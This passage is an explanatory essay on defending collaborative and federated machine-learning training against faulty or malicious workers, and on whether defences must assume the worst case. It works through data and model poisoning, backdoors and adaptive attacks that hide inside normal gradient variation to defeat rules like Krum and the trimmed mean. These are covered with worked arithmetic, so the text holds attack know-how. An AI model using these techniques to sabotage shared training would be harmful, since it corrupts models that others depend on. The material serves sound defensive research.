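# Hardware failures and malicious attackers in collaborative learning: is designing for the worst case necessary?

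## Collaborative training and the ways participants fail

In collaborative learning, many computers train a single machine-learning model together. They may be processors in one company's data centre, millions of phones, or servers at a few hospitals. Sharing the work lets a model learn from more data than one machine could handle, or from data that its owners refuse to hand over. It also makes the model depend on contributions that nobody can fully check. A chip may be defective, a program may contain a bug, someone's data may be mislabelled, or someone may want to sabotage the result. Much of the research on protecting such training covers all of these cases by assuming that up to a certain number of participants may do anything. Researchers disagree about whether this assumption is necessary, since it requires a defence to withstand a well-informed saboteur even where the only likely problem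 is a broken chip.

### One round of training

A model has a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

Distributed gradient descent splits this computation between a server and n workers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual round. The server sends the current parameters to every worker. Each worker draws some examples from its share of the data, computes the gradient on them and sends it back. The server then averages the n vectors and takes a step:

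new parameters = old parameters − γ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here gᵢ is the vector from worker i and γ is the step size. Then the next round begins. An honest worker, one that follows the procedure correctly on its true data, sees only a sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. If n honest workers sample independently from the same source, averaging their gradients reduces the typical error to 1/√n of a single worker's, so a hundred workers together are ten times as precise as one.

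In a common variant, each worker takes several steps on its own copy of the model and sends back the change in that copy instead of a gradient. The word "update" refers to either the gradient or the change.

That variant belongs mostly to federated learning, a form of collaborative training that Google researchers named in 2016, in which the raw data stay with the workers. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compares it with training in a data centre, which typically has between 1 and 1,000 workers. The data there sit in central storage, and any worker can read any part of them. If one machine looks suspicious, the operator can give its examples to another and compare the answers. A federated server cannot do this because it never receives the examples.

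Federated learning comes in two forms. The cross-device form runs on phones and similar devices, drawn from a population of up to ten billion. Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known example. A round might use 50 to 5,000 devices, a full training run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and any one phone will probably take part only once. The cross-silo form involves about 2 to 100 organisations, which usually take part in every round. *FedP3E* (2025), a paper on detecting malware, describes such participants as reliable and well-resourced, and gives hospitals, banks and research institutions as examples.

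The settings also differ in who holds the machines. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) notes that cloud operators secure training through system architecture, hardware and monitoring, whereas an outsider can reprogram a data owner's phone and take complete control of it.

### Faults, from the mildest to the most general

The mildest fault is a crash, in which a worker behaves correctly until it stops and then sends nothing. The server can detect the missing vector, and the effect depends on how it is programmed to respond. Blanchard and colleagues' server counts a missing vector as zero, while ordinary federated averaging takes the mean of the vectors that arrive. Crashes and dropouts are routine on phones. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out, for instance because the battery runs low.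 One remedy is to invite more devices than the round needs.

A delayed worker (a "straggler") computes a correct update but sends it late. The server can wait for the update, which slows everyone down, or ignore it, which has the same effect as the worker crashing. It can also apply the update late, but the parameters will have changed since the worker computed it, so the update will be slightly wrong.

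In silent data corruption, the hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal, so the worker sends it as usual. When a bit flips, the error can be almost any size depending on which bit it is, and nobody chooses the bit for its effect on training. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by less than one ten-millionth.

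Software bugs can do similar harm, but workers running the same faulty version all make the same mistake without colluding. Avent and colleagues give the example of a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of images, which a federated server cannot detect directly because it never sees the images.

In data poisoning, the worker follows the procedure correctly but its training data are corrupt. This can happen by accident, as when a user taps "not relevant" by mistake, or through a deliberate attack. Label poisoning, which changes only the labels of examples, has a limited effect on the gradient. For example, logistic regression turns an input x into a probability p that the label y is 1 rather than 0, and its gradient on one example is (p − y)x. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the gradient can never be longer than x, whatever the label. In a deep classifier with the usual loss, the label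 also enters the gradient through a bounded difference, and the rest of the network multiplies that difference by factors that don't depend on the label. A poisoner who can also alter x can produce larger gradients, limited by the range of inputs the worker's program accepts.

Model poisoning removes the limit, because the attacker skips the calculation and sends any update it chooses. A model poisoner can therefore send any update that data poisoning could produce. When Avent and colleagues wrote, it was still a conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, meaning that it can also send updates that no poisoned data would produce. They knew of no formal statement on the point. But they also note that far more people may be able to corrupt the data on a phone than to tamper with what its training software transmits, so data poisoning might come from many more workers.

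An attacker of either kind may want the model to perform badly overall, or may have a narrower goal. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, such as making it label green cars as birds, while leaving overall accuracy intact.

The last category is Byzantine failure, which is arbitrary behaviour. It includes everything above, so a Byzantine worker may send nothing, garbage, or a carefully built attack. Researchers normally assume that up to f of the n workers are Byzantine and give those f every advantage. In Chen and colleagues' version, they know all the data in the system, the programs that everyone runs and even the server's random choices. They can collude, and the attacker may control a different set of machines in each round. These assumptions define what a defence has to survive, without claiming that any real chip or hospital behaves this way.

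These faults are only roughly ordered by generality, since a delay is not a special case of a wrong sum. Comparing them on four separate properties shows their differences more clearly.

| Fault | How large can the error be? | Chosen with knowledge of other updates? | Do faulty workers coordinate? | Does the fault persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | One update goes missing; nothing false arrives | No | No, though a power cut can stop many at once | Until restart or replacement |
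| Delay | The gap between an old update and a fresh one | No | No, though a slow network can hold up many at once | Varies from round to round |
| Silent data corruption | From negligible to the largest number the format can hold | No | No | A stray bit flip happens once; a defective chip may err again |
| Label poisoning | Limited by the inputs and the current model | The attacker chooses the labels, usually without seeing other updates | Possibly | As long as the false labels stay in use |
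| Data poisoning that also alters inputs | Up to the range of inputs the program accepts | As for labels | Possibly | As long as the false data stay in use |
| Model poisoning | Any size | Possibly | Possibly | Every round in cross-silo training; perhaps a single round for one phone |
| Byzantine failure | Any size | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption, and the faulty set may change |

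A false label can be chosen deliberately, but the error it causes is small. Hardware failures can cause far larger errors, though nobody chooses them. Only the last two rows of the table allow errors that are both large and well chosen.

### Four workers, one of them faulty

For example, suppose four workers train a model with a single parameter, so each update is one number. Three are honest and send 1. If the fourth were honest too, the average would be 1.

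Suppose the fourth worker is stuck at 0. The average is then 3/4 = 0.75, so the model still moves in the right direction, but its step is a quarter too short. If the worker had crashed and the server divided by three instead of four, the average would be exactly 1, and the only loss would be that worker's data.

Now suppose that the fourth worker has a false label. The workers are training a logistic regression, every worker holds an example with x = −2 and true label y = 1, and the model currently gives p = ½. The honest gradient is (½ − 1)(−2) = 1. Flipping the label to 0 changes it to ½ × (−2) = −1, the only wrong value a false label can produce at this point in training. The average drops to (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which is worse than with the stuck worker but still has the correct sign.

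A flipped exponent bit might turn the fourth value into something like 10³⁸, making the average 2.5 × 10³⁷. One such step would wreck the model, but it would also be very easy to spot.

An attacker can do more damage than any of these. Suppose the attacker wants the average to be −5, which would move the model in the wrong direction, five times as far as an honest step. The four updates must then add up to −20. The three honest updates add up to 3, so the attacker sends −23.

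Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. Let S be the sum of the n − 1 honest updates and let U be the average that the attacker wants. The attacker sends

v = nU − S

and the server computes (S + nU − S)/n = U. The same algebra works when the updates are long vectors, one entry at a time, so a single worker who knows the others' updates can set the average to any value whatever. Blanchard and colleagues prove the slightly more general result that no fixed weighting helps. If the server multiplies each update by its own non-zero weight before adding them up, the attacker divides by its weight and gets its way regardless.

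If an attacker has to guess the sum of the honest updates and is off by e, the average misses the attacker's target by e/n. When honest updates resemble one another, their sum is easy to guess, so an attacker who cannot see them still gets close to the target. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model does not need an accurate guess.

To pull the average of 1,000 workers' updates to −5, a lone attacker would have to send −5,999 if everyone else sends 1. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, concede that such a large update would probably give the attacker away, but they point to subtler strategies. Ten colluding attackers among the 1,000 could reach the same average by sending −599 each. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warn that even a few moderately sized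 updates, which are hard to detect, can do significant damage.

### Three ways to limit one worker's influence

A robust aggregation rule replaces averaging with a method that limits how far outlying updates can move the result. The oldest such method is the median. For each parameter, the server sorts the values it has received and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if their number is even. In the example, the sorted values are −23, 1, 1, 1, so the median is 1. It would also be 1 with the stuck worker or the false label.

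The trimmed mean keeps more of the averaging. For each parameter, the server drops a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. With four workers and one value cut from each end, the server drops −23 and one of the 1s from the honest workers, and the mean of the remaining two values is 1.

In norm bounding, the server still averages the updates, but first shrinks any update longer than a maximum length M to that length, keeping its direction. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) starts from a simpler rule, in which the server ignores every update longer than M. An attacker who knows M would stay below it, so the two rules are equivalent against the strongest attacker. With M = 1 in the example, −23 shrinks to −1 and the average is 0.5, the same as with the false label. Norm bounding has reduced the model poisoner's damage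 to that of a label poisoner, but it does nothing about the label poisoner, whose update of −1 is already within the limit. The protection also depends on the choice of M. With M = 10, the attacker could still pull the average to (3 − 10)/4 = −1.75.

The median and the trimmed mean look perfect here only because the honest workers agree exactly. Real workers do not, particularly when their data differ, which researchers call heterogeneity. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing such rules, includes an example with three honest updates, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose mean is (4, 5, 6). The attacker sends that mean with its sign reversed, (−4, −5, −6). A trimmed mean that cuts one value from each end returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). This is better than the plain average, (2, 2.5, 3), but still well short of the honest mean. In the first entry,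 the rule removes the −4 but also the honest 7, leaving 1 and 4, which average only 2.5. Any value below 1 would have had the same effect, whether an attacker or a fault produced it.

The median and the trimmed mean also work only when most workers are honest. If two of the four workers send −23, both give −11.

The median and trimmed mean are difficult to use in federated learning because they compare individual updates, and operators of many federated systems want secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Norm bounding is easier to combine with secure aggregation because each worker can attach a proof that its update's norm is within the bound, although Avent and colleagues describe efficient proofs of this kind as an active research problem.

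### Where the Byzantine model came from

The assumption of arbitrary behaviour is much older than federated learning, and it began with broken equipment. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a reliable computer can cope with a component that gives conflicting information to different parts of the system. One of their examples is a faulty input unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. They presented this reliability problem as a story about traitorous generals who tell one ally to attack and another to retreat. In a later note on the paper, Lamport wrote that he had concluded a story was the best way to draw attention to a problem, and that the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem its new name.

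Their best-known result is that, with ordinary unsigned messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. That threshold doesn't apply to collaborative learning with a trusted server. Each worker sends one update, only to the server, so it can't send conflicting messages to different recipients, and rules like the median work as long as honest workers form a majority.

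The 1982 paper already distinguishes "random malfunction" from "malicious intelligence" when it discusses how processors might sign messages so that others cannot forge them. Against random malfunction, multiplying by a secret number is enough, because a malfunctioning processor would produce a valid signature only by luck. Against malicious intelligence, Lamport and colleagues refer the reader to cryptography. They conclude that protection against arbitrary faults seems inherently resource-intensive, and that designers can reduce the resources needed only by assuming something about which failures can occur. They add that designers cannot make such assumptions when a system needs extremely high reliability.

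Machine learning researchers adopted the Byzantine failure model around 2017, though Yin and colleagues cite a simple one-shot version from 2014. The two papers that did most to introduce it made essentially the same assumption but addressed different problems. Blanchard and colleagues considered industrial training on thousands of processors, and named stalled processes and biased samples as practical causes of Byzantine failure. Chen and colleagues, writing two months later, considered phones under an attacker's control. A year later, Yin and colleagues applied the assumption to crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels as well as coordinated attacks.

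González and colleagues still count hardware and software failures, corrupt local data and malicious intent as Byzantine behaviour. But the attacks they name for testing a defence are mostly adversarial. One reverses the sign of an update, one flips labels, and two others have variants that search for the attack strength that moves the server's result furthest from the mean of the honest updates. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of backdoors, also assumes an adversary, whose workers collude freely and adapt to the honest workers' updates.

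## The case for designing against the worst case

Several of the main advocates of worst-case guarantees have worked at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Julien Stainer wrote the 2017 paper proving that one worker can control the result when a server averages what the workers send. Guerraoui has since developed the theory with Nirupam Gupta, Rafaël Pinot and others. They argue that a server should use an aggregation rule with a proven limit on the damage that up to f of the n workers can do, whatever they send.

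One reason to design for the worst case is that a single guarantee covers every cause of failure. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and malicious players as sources of the same problem. An engineer who treated these causes separately would need a model of each, including how often bits flip, which labels users get wrong, and what an undiscovered bug will do. A guarantee that holds for every possible update needs no such models, because it applies to the numbers the server receives from each worker, however they were produced.

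Another reason to design for the worst case is that attackers adapt. A limit on the length of updates catches many flipped exponent bits, but an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it. Even attacks that don't adapt affect different defences very differently. González and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with ten honest workers, two attackers and very uneven data, and it did well against one attack but suffered under two others. Their software therefore records the best accuracy a defence reaches under each attack and scores the defence by the lowest of these figures. This score covers only the attacks somebody thought to include, so advocates of this view also want a proof.

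The chance of an attack is also hard to estimate from past failures. An operator can count a year's arithmetic errors and forecast the next year's, but an attack depends on a saboteur's decision, which in turn depends on what the model is worth and how well the operator protects it. If a log shows no attacks, the model may not yet have been worth attacking, or nobody may have noticed the attacks.

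That reasoning supports preparing for an attack, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Designing for the worst case still requires choosing f, which is difficult because if we can't tell from past failures whether anyone will attack, we can't tell how many workers an attacker would control either.

### How Krum picks an update

In the same 2017 paper, Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which selects an update that is close to many others.

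Suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter, and the server allows for two attackers, so n = 7 and f = 2. The five honest workers send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The attackers send −35 and −5.

A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one attacker but fails against two who cooperate. Here it picks −5, whose total is about 1,080, over the best honest update, 0.5, whose total is about 1,292. The point with the smallest total squared distance to all the updates is always their average, so one attacker submits −35 to drag the average of all seven to −5, and the other submits −5.

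Krum scores each worker's update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which here means three. More distant updates don't affect the score. The server uses the update with the lowest score.

| Update | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.17 |
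| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.45 |
| −5 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 101.06 |
| −35 | −5, 0.5, 0.9 | 3,449.06 |

Krum returns 1.2. The worker at −35 no longer helps its partner, because −35 isn't among anyone's three nearest neighbours. Each attacker has only one accomplice, so at least two of the three neighbours in its score must be honest. An attacker would have to submit an update close to the honest ones to be selected, and such an update can do much less harm in a single round.

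The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, which is just satisfied with seven workers, two of them attackers. For these values of n and f, it also requires the typical error of honest gradients to be less than about one-seventh of the true gradient's length. In the example the error is nearly a third of that length, so the theorem doesn't cover the example, even though Krum's answer is reasonable.

The accuracy condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks near a good model while the sampling noise remains. Blanchard and colleagues prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise. They point out that in that region, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

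### What a robust rule guarantees

Krum's original guarantee concerned the direction of the step. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a more general measure, which researchers now use to compare rules. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible list of updates x₁, …, xₙ and every group S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the group S)

where x̄ is the mean of the group. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that mean, and the average on the right measures how much the group's members differ. The server doesn't know which n − f workers are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be the honest one.

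An (f, κ)-robust rule therefore limits the attackers' influence in proportion to the honest workers' disagreement. If κ is 1, the output is never further from the honest mean than a typical honest update is. If the honest workers agree exactly, the rule must return their common value. Plain averaging has no finite κ, since one attacker can move the average anywhere. In the example, Krum's output is 0.2 away from the honest mean, so the squared error is 0.04. Dividing this by the honest spread of 0.092 gives a ratio of about 0.43. κ must be at least the largest such ratio over all possible updates.

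No rule can make κ zero. Suppose that five of the seven workers send 0 and two send 1. The five might be the honest ones, and they agree exactly, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest group might instead consist of the two workers at 1 and three of those at 0, with a mean of 0.4. The squared error is then 0.16 and the spread is 0.24, a ratio of two-thirds. The same argument for any n and f gives

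κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

Guessing f too high also raises the lower bound on κ. *Fixing by Mixing* gives the bound for a correct guess, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) extends it to guesses that are too high. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, κ is at least 0.125 for a rule designed for exactly 10 Byzantine workers and at least 0.5 for a rule designed for 30. Guessing too low is worse because the guarantee then disappears.

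The trimmed mean comes fairly close to the lower limit when attackers are few. Krum and the median don't, because their κ stays around 1 or higher even when f is a tiny share of n. Krum, for example, returns only one worker's update, so it loses the precision that averaging would bring.

Allouah and colleagues address this with a step called nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including the update itself. In the example, all five honest updates become exactly 1.0, while −5 becomes −0.28 and −35 becomes −7.52. Krum then returns 1.0. With this step, κ for Krum and the median scales roughly in proportion to the share of attackers, which is the best possible rate.

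The same paper connects κ to the trained model. If honest workers compute gradients on all their data, the model that training returns satisfies

(length of the gradient)² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

Here T is the number of rounds, C depends on the starting point and the loss function, and G² bounds how much the honest workers' gradients differ at any model. The second term disappears with enough training, but the first doesn't, and *Fixing by Mixing* also cites a proof that no method can remove it entirely. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) finds that the error also splits this way when workers compute gradients on samples. So unless the honest workers' data are alike, even an excellent rule can't guarantee the model they would have trained without the other workers.

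Many engineers prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 5, it would average all five honest updates in the example and return 1.0. The theory took much longer to develop. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slow version that recomputes the scores after each selection, but left the faster version, which computes them once, as an open problem.

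Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum, the faster version, is robust. They also defined κ*, the smallest κ that works for a given rule, because earlier papers had described bounds as tight when they were not. For 100 workers with 10 attackers, their formulas put κ* between about 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. Multi-Krum's upper limit is much lower, but the ranges overlap, so these bounds alone don't prove that it is more robust than Krum. Their definition of Krum counts one more neighbour than the 2017 paper's, which would make Krum return 1.0 instead of 1.2 in the example.

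### Attacks hidden in normal variation

The strongest evidence that attackers adapt comes from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019). It observed that existing defences all assumed an attacker would need to make large changes, and showed that small, coordinated changes could defeat those defences, including Krum and the trimmed mean. With 20% of workers corrupt, the accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, fell by 50%. The attackers didn't need to see the honest workers' data. They could also insert backdoors without reducing overall accuracy, so the operator would have less reason to suspect an attack.

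This is possible because gradients from honest workers are noisy, so the server has to accept a range of values as normal. If it accepted only the values nearest the middle, it would discard much of what honest workers send. An attacker who stays inside the normal range looks like an honest worker with a slightly unusual sample.

Over many rounds, though, random errors mostly cancel, while errors in a consistent direction accumulate. Suppose random errors with a typical size of 1 enter the model in every round. After 10,000 rounds they add up to about 100, because their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A steady push of only 0.1 per round adds up to 1,000. Random hardware errors rarely push in a consistent direction. A bit flip may cause an enormous error in one round, but nothing makes the next one push the model the same way.

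Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) turned this explanation into a theorem in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. Any rule that uses only the current round's updates, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, can leave an error that remains however long training lasts. The error is at least proportional to the share of attackers times the variance of honest gradients.

To fix this, they have each worker send a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum. Averaging shrinks the honest workers' random errors but not an attacker's persistent push, which begins to stand out. They prove that training then converges when the honest workers draw on the same data. They also find that the median and Krum can fail even without attackers, which is a separate drawback of robust rules.

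These results count against defences designed for large random errors, as the worst-case view predicts. They also pose a problem for that view, because some of the defeated rules had worst-case proofs. The proofs may still be correct, because the attacks exploited errors that the guarantees don't rule out. Krum's theorem stops applying once the noise is large compared with the gradient, and an (f, κ)-robust rule allows an error proportional to the honest workers' spread.

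That room grows when workers hold different kinds of data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 paper, revisited attacks designed for workers with similar data. Once adjusted to the larger differences between workers, these attacks often did more damage than newer ones built for heterogeneous data. The paper concludes that existing defences can "dramatically degrade" under realistic conditions.

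Other recent experiments mostly agree. In *ProDiGy*'s (2025) tests on CIFAR10, with three malicious workers out of ten, colluding attackers could manipulate many defences once the honest workers' data differed. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), one defence failed when attackers flipped labels, and another lost accuracy sharply when they reversed signs. Two more degraded severely under an attack that exploits differences in data. Each paper introduces a new defence that does well in its own tests, so the rankings need independent confirmation. The failures of older defences are easier to believe because different groups keep finding them.

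Multi-Krum has a new proof, but attacks can still degrade it. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) studies models that attach a range of uncertainty to each prediction. It reports that an attack within the honest workers' normal variation degraded several robust rules, particularly Krum and Multi-Krum. The paper's own method held up, but the paper doesn't claim that it would withstand attackers who adapt fully to it.

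### When a hardware fault is a special case

A worst-case guarantee covers broken chips as well as attackers. The inequality for an (f, κ)-robust rule holds whatever numbers the faulty workers send, including when a worker is stuck at zero or has a flipped exponent bit. But the guarantee applies to real machines only if they satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

The assumption that at most f workers are faulty at once is usually easy to satisfy if faults are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a wrong update in any round. The chance that more than five do so in the same round is then roughly one in a billion. Faults with a common cause, such as a defective software release installed on every worker, would break the assumption.

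The defences that use history also require the same workers to stay faulty throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if an attacker can corrupt a different set of workers in each round, no method can guarantee convergence to the best model. Temporary hardware faults move from machine to machine. They aren't coordinated, so they may be harmless in practice, but a proof that assumes a fixed set of f faulty workers doesn't cover them once more than f workers have failed at some point during the run.

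Momentum can turn a brief fault into a lasting one. Suppose a worker's running average keeps nine-tenths of its old value in each round, and a momentary bit flip puts an entry of 10³⁸ in one gradient. Unless something clears that entry, it takes more than 800 rounds to shrink to 1. The worker remains faulty throughout those rounds, during which bit flips may also corrupt other workers' gradients.

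A robust rule also helps only if the error arrives in a worker's update. It can't help if the fault corrupts the model that the server sends out, because every honest worker will then compute a correct gradient for the wrong model. It also can't help if processors add up the updates among themselves and a defective one corrupts the total. Even within an update, the proofs cover only real numbers, while faulty hardware can also produce the codes that computers use for infinity and "not a number". These codes can disrupt the sorting and distance calculations in a robust rule unless the programmer remembers to include a simple check for them.

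Finally, the server has to work correctly. Blanchard and colleagues assume this in a footnote and suggest running copies of the server to guard against its failure. Without such protection, silent data corruption can affect the server just as it can any worker, and Krum's guarantee doesn't cover errors in computing Krum itself.

A single worst-case guarantee covers isolated bad updates from a minority of workers, whatever their cause. An operator who worries mainly about hardware would still need other protection for the server, the shared software and the links between machines.

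### How many bad workers training can tolerate

Even with a perfect server, no rule can guarantee a useful result once half the workers are Byzantine. Suppose five workers send 0 and five send 10. The server cannot tell which group is honest. If it outputs 5, it is off by 5 in either case, and any other output is worse in one of them. The attackers can make this error as large as they like by sending values further from the honest ones.

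A server with other information, such as a small set of trusted data, may do better. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports tests in which 60% or 70% of workers were attackers. The most damaging of three attacks lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 82.7% when workers had similar data, and from 84.2% to 66.9% when their data differed most. The tests covered only those three attacks, and attackers who can send anything could choose others.

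Without extra information, heterogeneity lowers the tolerable share well below one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out by how much. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B, and assume that for every model,

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient on all of worker i's data and ḡ is the honest workers' mean gradient. G describes the disagreement that can remain even at the best shared model, where ḡ is zero. B describes how much the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point.

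Earlier theory used only a constant, G, to limit the spread of honest workers' gradients, which doesn't work even for fitting a straight line. In one of the paper's examples, two honest workers have gradients θ and 0, where θ is the model's single parameter. Their spread is θ²/4, so no fixed G can limit it for all values of θ.

With both numbers in place, a method can guarantee a bounded error only if

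f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

If B is 0, this gives the familiar limit of one half. If B is 1, fewer than a third of the workers can be Byzantine, and if B is 2, fewer than a sixth.

The definition of κ helps explain the formula. In the simple case where G is zero, the rule's squared error is at most κ times the honest spread, and so at most κB²‖ḡ‖². To be sure a step points downhill, the server needs the error to be smaller than the gradient, so κB² must be less than 1. The smallest κ any rule can have is f/(n − 2f). Substituting it gives fB² < n − 2f, which rearranges to the formula above.

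The proof that no method can do better uses three groups of workers. One group of f workers has losses that pull the model strongly towards a distant point z, and another f pull it just as strongly towards 0. The remaining n − 2f workers also pull it towards 0, but only weakly, because their losses are nearly flat. Either of the two strong groups could be Byzantine. Although n − f workers are honest in both cases, the third group pulls so weakly that the total pulls towards z and 0 are nearly equal. A larger B allows the third group's losses to be flatter, so fewer attackers are enough to make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

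Allouah and colleagues also saw a lower limit in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits. They gave each of ten honest workers images of a single digit, then added one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed the signs of their updates. They tested Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a related rule, all with nearest neighbour mixing. All four failed to converge once Byzantine workers made up more than a quarter of the total. Reversing a sign takes no inside knowledge, and a programming mistake could do it too, so heterogeneity can weaken protection against accidents as well as attacks.

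The formula can also give very low limits. For a broad class of convex problems, the paper shows that B² = 2r − 1 is always large enough, where r is the ratio of the steepest curvature of any worker's loss to a lower limit on the curvature of the shared loss. If r is 10, the resulting guarantee holds only when fewer than 1 in 21 workers are Byzantine. The true B for a particular problem may be smaller, and actual attacks may be milder than the worst case. In one of the paper's tests, training succeeded under four well-known attacks with three Byzantine workers out of ten, although each of the seven honest workers held just one data point. Allouah and colleagues describe earlier guarantees as "extremely conservative".

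## The case that worst-case guarantees are too conservative

Researchers usually test robust rules against a large share of Byzantine workers, often a fifth of the total or more. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022) argued that nobody could control that many participants in a large federated system, and that defences that need little computation are enough against the few an attacker could control. Two of its four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations.

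The paper covers only untargeted attacks, which try to lower a model's accuracy on everything. Earlier studies of such attacks assumed that 20% to 50% of workers were compromised, and for Gboard even 25% would mean 250 million phones.

One can accept every theorem and still object to the choice of f, the number of faulty or malicious workers a rule is designed to tolerate. A rule that works when 25% of workers are faulty or malicious also works when 0.01% are. But it may need much more computation, and some of these rules produce a less accurate model even when nobody attacks.

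### What it costs to control enough phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues judged two of eight kinds of attacker to be realistic. A data poisoner never sees the shared model and corrupts the data on some phones once, before training starts. A model poisoner has broken into the phones, sees the current model whenever the server picks one of them, and adapts each update to that model. They put the realistic limit on compromised workers at about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires much deeper access to each phone.

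These limits come from surveys of federated learning and from expert discussions, including a Google workshop in 2020. They are informed judgements rather than measurements.

The argument for the lower limit is mostly about money. A model poisoner could buy phones for about $25 each and take over their operating systems, pay for access to an existing botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build a new one by compromising a popular app. The attacker must then evade antimalware software and Android's own checks for tampering, and may also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. Anyone who managed all this could probably earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

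An insider at the app's developer might more easily gain control of 10% or more of the phones, but could probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

The cost argument is convincing against the older assumptions, since 250 million phones at $25 each would cost $6.25 billion before any engineering. It is less convincing as support for a fixed limit of 0.01%, because the share of phones an attacker can afford depends on the size of the system. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. If the attacker added the same 100,000 phones to a system with a million honest ones, the attacker would control about 9% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless apply their limits to every cross-device system with about a thousand or more workers.

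The point about more profitable crimes also assumes that the attacker wants money quickly. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest that a company might poison a rival's model to gain a competitive advantage, and stealing passwords wouldn't achieve that. They also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, whereas *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) tests attacks with one fake worker for every five genuine ones.

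### The experiments

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated training on three datasets. They divided FEMNIST (handwritten characters) among 34,000 workers, CIFAR10 (photographs) among 1,000, and Purchase (shopping records) among 5,000. The server picked 50 workers at random in each round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had typically used 50 to 100 workers in total, all of whom took part in every round.

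They also designed stronger attacks than existing ones. Their data poisoners change each example's label, in one version to the class that a stand-in model rates least likely. The poisoners then make extra copies with random noise added to the inputs, because more mislabelled data produces a larger and more harmful update. In the main tests, a poisoner on FEMNIST used 20,000 examples, compared with about 20 for an honest worker.

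The model poisoners train the model to increase its loss, then scale the resulting update to do as much harm as possible under the server's aggregation rule. If the server uses plain averaging, they multiply the update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰. If it uses norm bounding, they know the limit and send an update of exactly that length. If it uses Multi-Krum, they look for the largest multiple that the rule will still accept.

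These attackers know the defence and adapt to it, much like those in the worst-case view, and differ from them mainly in number.

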